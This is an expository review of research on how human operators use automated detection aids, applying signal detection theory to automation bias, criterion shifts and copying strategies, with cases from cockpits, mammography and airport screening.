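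A later test did not support the idea that the feel of the joystick explained the controllers' advantage. Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not, expecting detection to suffer without the resistance, but it did not (recounted in Gawron, *Is Something Wrong?*, 2019). Controllers may instead have learned more about how the system behaves. In the experiment with separate groups, people who had already controlled the system were better at monitoring it than people with no manual experience, while people who had already monitored it had only a brief advantage on their first day of controlling it. Yet controllers still did better than monitors who had manual training, so earlier learning cannot be the whole explanation.

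Other kinds of fault give the opposite result. In a landing simulator, Ephrath and Curry (1977) found that 15 professional pilots detected faults more slowly when they were flying the affected axis by hand, and the only faults that went unnoticed were on axes under manual control. Those faults pushed the aircraft gradually off course. Wickens and Kessel point out that correcting such a drift does not require a new way of steering, so the pilots would have learned little from their own movements. Both results fit a proposal by William Rouse, cited by Gawron, that manual control helps if it supplies useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work.

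These designs can separate some causes of a difference in sensitivity, but none separates reluctance from expectation. The evidence that manual operators are more conservative comes from only 14 people in two experiments. That evidence is reason enough to check the baseline when a study compares manual with automated operation, but too little to support a correction of any particular size.

### The same events with and without an aid

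The second comparison keeps the operator's task the same and adds an aid. Much of this research comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who study automation bias. In work with airline-style cockpits in which computer screens replace most dials, they and their colleagues define this bias by two errors that people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of searching carefully for information. An omission error is failing to respond to an event because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's advice when other available information contradicts it.

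Omission errors are hard to interpret without a control group, since people also miss events when they have no aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a group. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. For half the students, an aid announced these events and told them what to do.

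Everyone with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The unaided group faced the same events without announcements.

| Events | Unaided group | Aided group |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 71.9 correct | 83.0 correct |
| Aid silent (6) | 0.2 missed | 2.4 missed |
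| Aid wrong (6) | about 0 errors | 3.9 errors |
| All (100) | 83.7 correct | 88.7 correct |

The aided group therefore did better overall but made almost all of the errors on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. The unaided group's figure of about zero comes from subtracting its other scores from its total. For the events on which the aid was silent, Skitka counted any response as a detection, even the wrong button, so those events were scored more leniently than the 88 ordinary events. This does not affect the comparison between groups.

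With the aid, operators gained 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 because of its mistakes. A less accurate aid, or a different mix of events, could easily have made their overall performance worse than manual operation.

Neither a difference in workload nor excessive trust in the aid explains the result well. The groups rated the task equally difficult, reported equal effort and did not differ significantly in tracking. People with the aid thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and this feeling had a correlation of 0.66 with commission errors.

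### Omission and commission errors as criteria

In signal detection theory, an omission error is a miss by the operator when the aid is silent, and a commission error involving alarms is a false alarm by the operator after the aid's alarm. People who often make omission errors have a conservative criterion when the aid is silent, requiring a lot of evidence to report a signal, while those who often make these commission errors have a liberal criterion after an alarm and require little. Automation bias therefore looks like a contingent criterion that has shifted too far, whereas most of the threshold experiments found too small a shift.

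The results for Skitka's aided group allow a rough estimate of the criterion after an alarm. The group responded correctly to 94% of the correct announcements and followed 65% of the wrong ones, which gives a c of −0.99 and a d′ of 1.2. The low d′ is surprising. The gauges and map were always right, and the unaided group made almost no errors on the same six events, so participants who checked them should have been able to tell a true announcement from a false one nearly every time.

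This suggests that many participants did not check the announcements. They accepted 65% of the wrong ones. If they followed the same share of all announcements without checking, and otherwise performed like the unaided group, they would respond correctly to 94% of the correct announcements, which is the figure Skitka observed. A very liberal c can therefore come from unchecked alarms as well as from lenient judgement of evidence, although the match does not prove that people behaved this way.

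It is harder to calculate c for events on which the aid stayed silent. The aided group detected 59% of them and the unaided group 97%, but c also depends on how often people responded when nothing had happened and the aid was silent. If that rate was 1% in both groups, for example, c would be +1.05 with the aid and +0.22 without it, and d′ would be 2.6 with the aid and 4.2 without it. The description "conservative after silence" fits equally well whether people missed events because they had stopped watching the gauges and so lacked evidence, or because they saw doubtful readings and were unwilling to act on them.

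*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. It attributes omission and commission errors largely to attention, and finds that experts and novices make both kinds.

An aided group and an unaided group can still have the same overall criterion. In the invented sonar example, the operator's c was −0.04 with the liberal aid and 0 without it. The table sorts the operator's errors by what the aid did, assuming the aid's errors are independent of the operator's.

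| Images | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 90 mines that the aid marks | 23 misses | 7 misses |
| 10 mines that the aid overlooks | 3 misses | 7 misses |
| 24 empty images that the aid marks | 6 false alarms | 13 false alarms |
| 76 empty images that the aid leaves unmarked | 20 false alarms | 3 false alarms |
| All 200 images | 52 errors | 30 errors |

Misses and false alarms are about equally common in each column, so neither set of decisions is biased overall. But with the aid, 20 of the 30 errors are on the 34 images that the aid got wrong, compared with only 9 of the 52 errors without it. The operator is lenient after an alarm and strict after silence, and these biases cancel out in the total, but each still causes its own errors.

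If operators behaved the same way at both settings, a liberal threshold would lead to fewer omission errors and more commission errors, because the aid would miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms. Over the same 200 images, the sonar aid would miss 22 mines and mark 12 empty images at its conservative setting, but miss 10 mines and mark 24 empty images at its liberal one. If the extra false alarms led operators to check alarms more often, commission errors would rise by less.

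### When an aid does not lead to more misses

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task …*, found that an automated aid had almost no effect on how many conflicts people missed, although they had expected it to make people miss more. Forty students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half had an aid that announced conflicts, in which two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. The aid missed two conflicts, one early in the session and one near the end. Each group of 20 therefore had 40 chances to detect these conflicts. The group with the aid detected 35, and the group without it detected 36.

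The aid slowed detection of the first missed conflict, which took 14 seconds without it and 28 seconds with it. For the second, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was not significant. The gap closed mainly because the unaided group became slower, as people tend to do when they monitor a screen for a long time.

There were so few missed conflicts that the experiment could not rule out a loss of perhaps 15 percentage points, but a loss as large as the 38 points in Skitka's experiment is very unlikely in this task. The students had no joystick task to divide their attention. They also had to scan the aircraft labels for another kind of fault that the aid never announced, so they had a reason to keep looking where a missed conflict would appear.

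The 2010 review concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for attention. Gawron summarises an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues in which participants steered and managed fuel while also looking after an engine display. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually, but fewer than 40% when an automated system did the monitoring.

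In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with an imperfect aid. Out of six opportunities for each kind of error, they made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "verify" to every instruction from the aid made a significant difference to either kind of error.

Explaining the two errors to students in advance reduced commission errors but did not significantly change omission errors. Students who had this training made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among students who were only told that they must check the aid's instructions. The training seems to have made people more careful about alarms but no more watchful during silence. An alarm directs the operator to a particular gauge at a particular moment, so a trained person knows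 when to check. During silence nothing prompts a check, and the operator has to keep looking at every gauge while doing everything else.

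## Which decision strategies explain the operator's shift

Operators say "signal" more readily after an alarm than after silence, and several decision strategies could produce this shift. An operator might always weigh the evidence but require a little less of it after an alarm, and could then still reject a false alarm when the image is clearly empty. Another operator might copy the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest, and would then accept some false alarms however obvious they are.

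### The sluggish criterion

Even without an aid, people move their criterion too little when signals become rarer or one kind of error becomes more serious. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar list examples from factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. An aid's output changes the odds of a signal just as a new base rate does, so people probably adjust too little to it as well.

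The earliest aided experiment in their review is by Ingleby (1974), who had people listen for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. Listeners changed their criterion with the cue, but by clearly less than they should have, except when the cue was highly valid. They then seemed to pay less attention to the sound and gave the cue more weight, although the sound alone was still the better source. Murrell (1977) asked people to detect a longer line among 16 lines in four groups. They again responded too weakly to the cue, and the cue helped them only when it pointed to a particular group.

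Two later experiments used simulated production tasks. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but kept responding to a completely uninformative one until the end of the experiment. They found this warning especially hard to ignore when the display combined it with the information they had to judge. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, Maltz and Meyer (2001) showed people a red or green cue, then a brief temperature reading, and had them decide from the reading whether to halt production. Participants mostly ignored worthless and weak cues and relied only on highly valid ones, though the presence of cues changed how much risk they took.

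Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people give valid aids too little weight and worthless aids too much. The evidence that people underweight valid aids is much stronger. The students in Meyer's study did give worthless warnings too much weight, but Maltz and Meyer's participants mostly did not, perhaps because they had to keep their eyes on the reading.

Making the task more effortful does not seem to make people rely more on an aid. In *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues* (2013), Botzer, Meyer and Parmet had people sort items as intact or faulty by their pattern of light and dark areas. People responded more strongly to more valid cues, though still too weakly. Lowering the contrast of the items did not change how strongly people responded to the cues. The researchers recommend such cues because they save effort without necessarily making people depend on them too much.

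Douer and Meyer measured how the shortfall varies with the abilities of the operator and the aid. Sixty students judged whether a rectangle came from a taller population, representing defective products, or a shorter one, representing intact products. The two populations overlapped heavily for half of the students (d′ = 1) and less for the other half (d′ = 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak aid and an accurate one. The table gives the distance between the criteria after "defective" and "intact" indications.

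| Operator's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal distance | Observed distance | Ideal team d′ | Observed team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students moved their criterion further for the more accurate aid, and weaker students moved theirs further than stronger ones, as they should have. But weaker students with the more accurate aid moved only half as far as they should have, and would have done better to copy every answer the aid gave. Stronger students with the less accurate aid (third row) moved exactly as far as they should have on average, yet the team's d′ was still 0.2 below the ideal, so too small a shift cannot explain that loss. People may also have used the aid inconsistently, or judged the rectangles less well than the experiment assumed.

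### Seven models of one aided task

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with the predictions of seven strategies. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting a speckled mineral into orange and blue strains. Each image consisted of random dots, 52% of them in the dominant colour on average. The analysis treats orange as the signal, so "orange" counts as "yes" and "blue" as "no".

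The aid had a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold, so it was right on 93% of trials, and participants knew this figure. They saw its answer before each image and learned after each trial whether they had been right. After practice, everyone completed 100 trials with the aid and 100 without it. The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants and nearly the same design. In the first and third, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, and the third added a points score. The main analysis left out five people whose unaided d′ was below 0.5.

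Two of the models assume that people average the aid's full evidence with their own. In one they give more weight to the better source, and in the other they weight both equally. The remaining five need only the aid's yes or no. Two of these are the contingent criterion model with optimal criteria and the either-detector rule, both described earlier. The other three work as follows:

- If the better detector decides, an operator who is less sensitive than the aid copies all of its answers, and one who is more sensitive ignores it.
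- Under probability matching, the operator copies the aid on 93% of trials, the same proportion as the aid gets right, and decides alone on the others. People behave this way in many guessing tasks, including some where they must respond to alarms without seeing any other evidence, although always choosing the likelier option would win more often.
- Under the coin-flip model, the operator settles every disagreement with the aid at random. This amounts to copying it on half of all trials.

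With the aid, participants' average hit rate rose from about 0.82 to 0.90 and their false-alarm rate fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. Their d′ rose by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The next table shows how far each model's predicted aided d′ was from the observed value in Bartlett and McCarley's pooled data.

| Model | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by ability | +1.00 |
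| Equally weighted average | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | +0.69 |
| Either detector | +0.46 |
| Better detector decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

Participants did much better with the aid, but not as well as they would have done by copying it every time. Seeing numbers for the strength of the aid's evidence apparently made no difference, since the group that saw only "orange" or "blue" improved just as much. In later experiments, Bartlett presented the evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, among other formats, and people used it inefficiently in every format.

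None of the models fitted both d′ and the criteria. Participants' criterion was 1.26, 1.33 and 1.27 lower after "yes" than after "no" in the three experiments. Probability matching came closest to the observed d′, but it predicts a much larger difference between the criteria, with each about 1.4 further from neutral than observed. The optimal criteria were also too extreme, by about 0.7 each. The coin-flip model came within about 0.2 of both criteria but underestimated d′.

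### Different strategies behind the same shift

An example shows why both measures are necessary. A hypothetical operator has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion when working alone, which is roughly the average in these experiments. The operator then uses the same aid, and their errors are independent of the aid's.

| How the operator uses the aid | Overall d′ | c after "yes" | c after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
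| Ignores it | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal criteria | 3.27 | −1.32 | +1.32 |
| Sluggish criteria | 2.95 | −0.65 | +0.65 |
| Copies it on 93% of trials | 2.90 | −1.93 | +1.93 |
| Copies it on 50% of trials | 2.42 | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Copies it on 40% of trials | 2.33 | −0.65 | +0.65 |

An operator with sluggish criteria and one who copies the aid on 93% of trials reach almost the same d′, but their measured criteria are very different. An operator who copies the aid on 40% of trials has exactly the same measured criteria as the sluggish one, even though the copier's own criterion never moves. The copier's answers lean towards the aid only because some of them are the aid's answers. A researcher who measured criteria of −0.65 and +0.65 therefore could not tell whether the operator had required less evidence after the aid's "yes" or had copied the aid on 40% of trials without looking at the image.

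The two strategies differ in how well the operator separates signal from noise after a given answer from the aid. With sluggish criteria, d′ after "yes" is still 2. If the operator copies the aid on 40% of trials, d′ falls to about 1.3, because the copied answers are the same whether or not a signal is present. A normal d′ after an alarm is good evidence that people did not copy, but a low one does not prove that they did, since d′ also falls if the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

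Bartlett and McCarley's data are too sparse to give a precise figure of this kind. In 100 aided trials the aid was wrong about seven times, so each participant saw only three or four blue images that the aid called orange. The false-alarm rate after "yes" is calculated from those images alone. Bartlett and McCarley also added 0.5 to every cell, which pulls the criteria noticeably towards neutral when counts are this small. Even a participant who copied every answer from the aid would show a c of only about −1.75 after "yes", and one with the ideal c of −1.32 would show about −1.14. This correction accounts for some, but not most, of the gap between observed and ideal criteria.

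Bartlett and McCarley also fitted models to the uncorrected counts, this time estimating from the data how far the criteria moved or how often people copied. They scored each model on how well it fit, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence. The sluggish-criteria model scored 2375 and the copying model scored 2374, which is too close to favour either. The either-detector rule (4120) and the rule that the better detector decides (2652) did far worse.

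The fitted criteria were −0.54 and +0.60, against ideal values of −1.19 and +1.19. The copying model fitted equally well only on the assumption that people's copying rates were spread evenly between never and always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would show no common tendency, so they tentatively preferred sluggish criteria. They also proposed a better test, based on when operators overrule the aid. An operator with sluggish criteria should do so mainly when their own evidence is strong, while a copier should do so equally often whether the evidence is strong or weak.

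A third possibility is that participants combined sluggish criteria with copying. In the worked example, with a difference of 1.3, sluggish criteria raise d′ by 0.95 and copying raises it by 0.33. The observed rise of 0.54 falls between the two, as it might if participants did some of each. This is only a hint, because differences between participants could also have lowered the average.

Lana Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues tested the mixture in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*. In two experiments, participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. For some groups, the typical readings for signal and noise were further apart, which made the task easier. The researchers fitted three models: sluggish criteria, copying the aid on some trials, and a mixture in which people choose between the two at random on every trial. The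 mixture fitted best, which weakens the earlier argument for sluggish criteria alone. It also means that teaching people more about the ideal criteria would correct only part of the problem, because they don't use a criterion of their own on trials when they copy the aid.

### Less efficient use of better aids

In Douer and Meyer's experiment, the largest shortfall occurred when a weak operator had a good aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found the same pattern among 127 people. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants, and everyone worked both with and without the aid. The researchers used the method in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* to compare each person's aided d′ with the best possible given their unaided ability. Performance was below this optimum throughout, and the gap was largest when the aid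 was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The loss of accuracy was substantial.

People have most to gain from an aid when it is better or the task is harder, but they fall short of using it optimally in these conditions. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people's failure to depend on the aid more as it improves or the task gets harder. Bartlett's experiments with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable suggest the same. People were closest to optimal with the 60% reliable aid, but only because the right way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it.

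One habit could produce all of these results. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 1.5 uses criteria of −0.5 after "yes" and +0.5 after "no", whatever the quality of the aid. The aids in the table have neutral thresholds, and signals are as common as noise.

| Aid's reliability | Correct with the fixed criteria | Correct with ideal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| 60% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
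| 85% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| 96% | 88.3% | 96.1% |

This operator gives a worthless aid too much weight and loses nearly three percentage points. With the 60%-reliable aid the loss is negligible, and with the best aid it is almost eight points. The same person would appear too trusting in one experiment and too sceptical in another without changing their behaviour. The rectangle experiment shows that people do adjust somewhat, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but adjusting too little has the same kind of effect.

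### Whether the aid moves the criterion or the evidence

All of these models assume that the aid leaves the operator's view of the evidence unchanged. Response times can help test this assumption. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used an evidence-accumulation model, in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately over time. The operator gives the answer whose evidence reaches its threshold first.

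In this model, an operator who requires less evidence for the answer the aid recommends has a lower threshold for that answer and should give it faster. The aid might instead make evidence build up faster for the recommended answer (excitation) or more slowly for the other answer (inhibition). Excitation strong enough to reach the threshold would let the operator answer on the aid's advice alone, whereas with inhibition the operator would still need evidence from the display.

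Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close. For half of the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. When the aid was right, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, and correct answers took about as long as they did without it (2.08 seconds versus 2.03). When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell from 89% to 73%, and correct answers slowed from 2.02 to 2.48 seconds.

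Good advice made people more accurate but no faster, and bad advice slowed those who resisted it. Inhibition explains both effects. The fitted model showed strong inhibition and only weak excitation. Thresholds hardly differed between aided and unaided work, and the data did not support a version of the model in which the aid's recommendation shifted the thresholds.

When the two kinds of trial are pooled, the same answers still yield a shift in c, from about −0.47 after "conflict" to +0.47 after "no conflict". Signal detection theory cannot distinguish an operator who moves the cutoff from one who keeps it fixed and subtracts a constant from the evidence, because both give the same yes/no answers. The contingent criterion model may therefore predict the answers correctly even if the cutoff doesn't move.

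Whether this shift was smaller than ideal depends on the payoffs. If all errors were equally bad, the ideal criteria would be about −0.90 and +0.90, and participants shifted only half that far. But the bonus scheme gave one point for a correct answer and took away one for wrongly rejecting the aid's advice and nine for wrongly accepting it. With those payoffs, the ideal criteria are only −0.24 and +0.24, so participants relied on the aid more than they should have. They did not know the exact figures, but they knew they would lose substantially more points for wrongly accepting advice than for wrongly rejecting it. The larger penalty may also have discouraged them from answering on the aid's advice alone.

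*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Loft and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, tested aids that were 75% or 95% reliable. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. With the more reliable aid, people counted the advice itself as evidence for an answer, and this effect was stronger in those who trusted the aid more. Because the way people use advice can change with the aid, results from one aid don't necessarily apply to all of them.

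The evidence for inhibition is also uneven. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* includes a new analysis of a related experiment, in which some blocks also required a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. The odds favoured inhibition by about 550 to 1 in those blocks, but were even in blocks without the extra task.

An older and stronger objection is that criteria may not shift at all. Balakrishnan (1998), in *Measures and interpretations of vigilance performance*, pointed out that almost all the evidence for criterion shifts in long monitoring tasks came from β. Because β is calculated from hit and false-alarm rates using the assumptions of signal detection theory, it cannot show that those assumptions are right.

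Balakrishnan's alternative test used confidence ratings. If an operator with a d′ of 2 has a conservative criterion (c = +0.5), evidence just below the cutoff is 2.7 times as likely on a signal trial as on a noise trial. Hesitant "no" answers should therefore make up a larger share of responses to signals than of responses to noise. Balakrishnan did not find this pattern, even when signals were rare and people had been watching for a long time, and concluded that the criterion was not biased. Rare signals may instead have changed the relative widths of the two evidence curves, or the point at which people stopped gathering evidence.

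Treisman (2002) replied in *Is signal detection theory fundamentally flawed?* that the fault lay in Balakrishnan's arguments, not in the theory. Mueller and Weidemann (2008) argued in *Decision noise* that people apply their cutoffs inconsistently, and that this can hide a real shift if the boundaries between confident and hesitant answers vary from trial to trial. Many "no" answers based on very weak evidence, most of them on noise trials, would then be classed as hesitant and cancel out the expected excess of signals in that category. Mueller and Weidemann's classification experiment and their fits to earlier data suggested that this inconsistency was substantial.

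Their reply removes the main reason for thinking that criteria never shift, but it does not prove that a shift in β always comes from a moving criterion. Researchers still use the criterion to explain why detection declines during long watches, for example in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026). Using c instead of β does not avoid the objection, since both are calculated from the same two rates under the same assumptions. The rates themselves are not in dispute. If an operator accepts half of all false alarms, that rate is the same whether the cause is a lower cutoff, weaker evidence against the alarm or copying the alarm.

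### From neutral aids to liberal ones

Most of the aids in the model-fitting experiments had neutral thresholds. With such an aid, an operator who gave it too little weight would shift the criterion too little, by the same amount after "yes" and after "no". Experiments with neutral aids therefore cannot show whether people give a liberal aid's silence more weight than its alarms, as they should. Ingleby and Murrell varied the cue's threshold and still found too small a response overall. But in their blurred-digit experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues found that, with a liberal aid, the two shifts can fall short by very different amounts.

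The strategies also differ in how much a liberal setting would affect the operator's final decisions. This example uses the sonar aid at its two settings and an operator with a d′ of 1.5 who is neutral when working alone. Each pair of figures gives the final hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| How the operator uses the aid | Conservative setting | Liberal setting | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
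| Fixed criteria of −0.6 and +0.6 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.88 / 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Copies it on 40% of trials | 0.78 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Copies it on 83% of trials | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.79 |

The last row is probability matching, since the sonar aid is right on 83% of trials at both settings. This model predicted d′ well in the dot experiments, but it implies that about four fifths of the aid's change in bias would reach the final decisions. The ratio was only about 0.22 for uninformed participants in the sonar experiment, so the model would probably have overstated the effect several times over. It is best used only as a rough guide to aided d′, as Bartlett and McCarley recommend.

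Fixed criteria and occasional copying again have almost the same transfer ratio, but researchers can tell them apart by their hit and false-alarm rates, because copying leads to more misses and more false alarms at either setting. A liberal aid would also make the test based on d′ after an alarm more practical. In 100 noise trials, the liberal sonar aid raises 24 false alarms, compared with about seven for the aid in the dot experiments, so researchers could measure much more accurately how often people accept them. However, the liberal aid would be silent on fewer trials, so a study would need several hundred trials per person to show whether people had stopped looking for the mines that the aid missed or had looked and demanded too much evidence.

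## Evidence from medicine, airport security and air traffic control

In most of the experiments described so far, students judged material in which about half of the cases contained a signal, but signals are usually far rarer in real jobs. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Operators who use a liberal aid in a real job may therefore already be conservative because signals are rare.

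### Computer prompts in a search for rare cancers

Computer-aided detection software adds marks, called prompts, to suspicious areas on mammograms, the x-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In Kunar's first experiment, 20 volunteers with an average age of 19 and no training in reading mammograms searched for cancers that Kunar had inserted digitally. In each of two conditions, they saw 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. In the automatic condition, any prompts appeared with the image. In the on-request condition, people first answered without help, and could then ask to see the image again with any prompts and change their answer.

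The prompts appeared on 80 of the 100 cancer images and 225 of the 900 clean ones, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of −0.08. This criterion is liberal for such rare targets, even though c is close to zero. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best β would be 9. The prompts had a β of 0.88, which would be best if a miss were about ten times as bad as a false alarm. On 20 of the 80 prompted cancer images, the prompt was in the wrong place, so only 60 of the 305 prompts, or 20%, marked a cancer.

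With automatic prompts, people missed 26% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. With prompts on request, they missed 32% and had a false-alarm rate of 17%. Incorrect prompts on images without cancer increased false alarms in both conditions. Automatic display probably produced more false alarms because people saw every incorrect prompt, whereas those who had to request prompts looked at them on only 34% of trials. On those trials, incorrect prompts led to more false alarms than in the automatic condition, perhaps because people asked for help when they were already in doubt.

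Calculated from these averages, c is −0.06 with automatic prompts and +0.24 with prompts on request, so automatic display made people more liberal by 0.30. Kunar's own analysis instead found a higher c in the automatic condition and no difference in d′. Kunar calls a similar mismatch in a second experiment "puzzling". The analysis may have produced the opposite result partly because it calculated c separately for correct, misplaced and missing prompts and weighted them equally, although correct prompts were three times as common as misplaced ones. The error rates are easier to interpret than either value of c. The study had no condition without prompts, so it cannot show how far either kind of display moved people from their unaided criterion.

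In the second experiment, 20 people always saw the prompts after giving a first answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared automatically, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from images where the prompt was in the wrong place. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so anyone who mistook the marked area for a cancer scored a hit. They also spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first, which left little time for a new search. Some of the extra hits may therefore have been false alarms on images that happened to contain a cancer elsewhere.

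Kunar expects experienced radiologists to disregard wrong prompts more easily than novices do. But experience does not remove the effect of rarity. When Evans and colleagues added known cancers to trained readers' ordinary work, the readers missed 30% of them. Clinical studies from 2007 to 2015, which predate current AI systems, found that computer prompts did little to improve cancer detection. Kunar notes that developers usually test such software on image sets with many more cancers than a clinic would see.

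### The price of a small liberal shift

If Kunar's overall error rates apply to all 1,000 images, participants found 6 more cancers with automatic display than with display on request, but raised 117 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra cancer. If the same rates held with one cancer per hundred images, there would be about 215 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

The trade-off also depends on how liberal the operator already is. Suppose an operator and aid with an overall d′ of 2.5 judge 10,000 cases, of which 100 are signals, and a more liberal aid lowers the overall criterion by 0.1, about as much as it did for the uninformed volunteers in the sonar experiment.

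| Change in overall c | Signals found | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.1 to +1.0 | 56 to 60 | 93 to 121 | 7 |
| +0.6 to +0.5 | 74 to 77 | 318 to 397 | 25 |
| 0 to −0.1 | 89 to 91 | 1,046 to 1,238 | 112 |

In the middle row, the operator finds about three more signals and raises 78 more false alarms. The last column is roughly the odds against a signal, 99, divided by β at the operator's cutoff. The shift in the middle row is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe when a miss is an undetected bomb and a false alarm is an unnecessary bag search. If the operator were already neutral, the same shift would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 112 times as bad.

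Better sensitivity can lower c by the same amount without adding false alarms. If the aid raised d′ from 2.5 to 2.7 and the operator kept false alarms at 318, the operator would find 80 signals instead of 74. The criterion would still fall from +0.6 to +0.5, because the midpoint between the two curves would have moved. A study of rare signals that reports only a more liberal c therefore omits how many false alarms came with the extra detections, which is what a clinic or an airport most needs to know.

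### Airport screeners and explosives detectors

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) nearly repeated the sonar experiment with professional airport security screeners, who searched simulated x-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas. Huegli describes the results in *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a security research centre in Zurich. The table adds d′ and c for the three detectors compared in the study.

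| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.92 | −0.12 | 30% | 28% |
| Conservative | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | +0.70 | 50% | 48% |
| Part-time | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.84 | +1.23 | 30% | 32% |

The liberal detector resembled machines in use at the time, and the part-time one represented a policy of using such a machine on only a quarter of bags. The liberal and conservative detectors had almost the same sensitivity, so comparing them shows the effect of the threshold. Judging from the shares of alarms that were true, explosives were present in roughly 8% or 9% of the images.

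The screeners' final false-alarm rates were similar with all three detectors and only slightly higher than without one, so the screeners must have cleared most of the liberal detector's false alarms. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, which shows that they were not dismissing alarms at random. But they also dismissed about half of the liberal detector's true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. The differences between the detectors' thresholds seem to have had little effect on the final false-alarm rate, but the newsletter does not report c for the final decisions, so the transfer ratio is unknown.

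Screeners accepted almost exactly the share of alarms that were true. CASRA interprets their low acceptance of the liberal detector's alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect, but a perfect screener would also accept that share, so the match alone is not evidence of distrust. The true alarms that screeners dismissed are better evidence, but whether they show too much distrust depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a screener's own d′ for bare explosives is 1 and 30% of alarms are true. The ideal criterion then accepts only 36% of the true alarms if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but 97% if a miss is ten times as bad. Missing a bomb is surely more than ten times as bad, so the screeners were probably too conservative.

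Only about 1% to 2% of the images airport screeners see contain explosives, including simulated explosives that the authorities use as tests. At a rate of 1%, about 4% of the liberal detector's alarms would be true, compared with about 11% of the conservative detector's. If screeners kept accepting alarms in proportion to the share that were true, they would dismiss nearly all alarms.

When fewer than half of the alarms are true, CASRA recommends a different procedure, in which screeners send every bag with an alarm for a further search and still inspect the other bags themselves. This either-detector rule makes the final decisions at least as liberal as the aid's. CASRA considers it practical if the detector marks 5% of bags but not if it marks 20%. The rule prevents screeners from dismissing true alarms, but it works best with a detector that raises few false ones. Newer detectors may make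 the choice easier, since some have a hit rate above 80% and a false-alarm rate below 10%.

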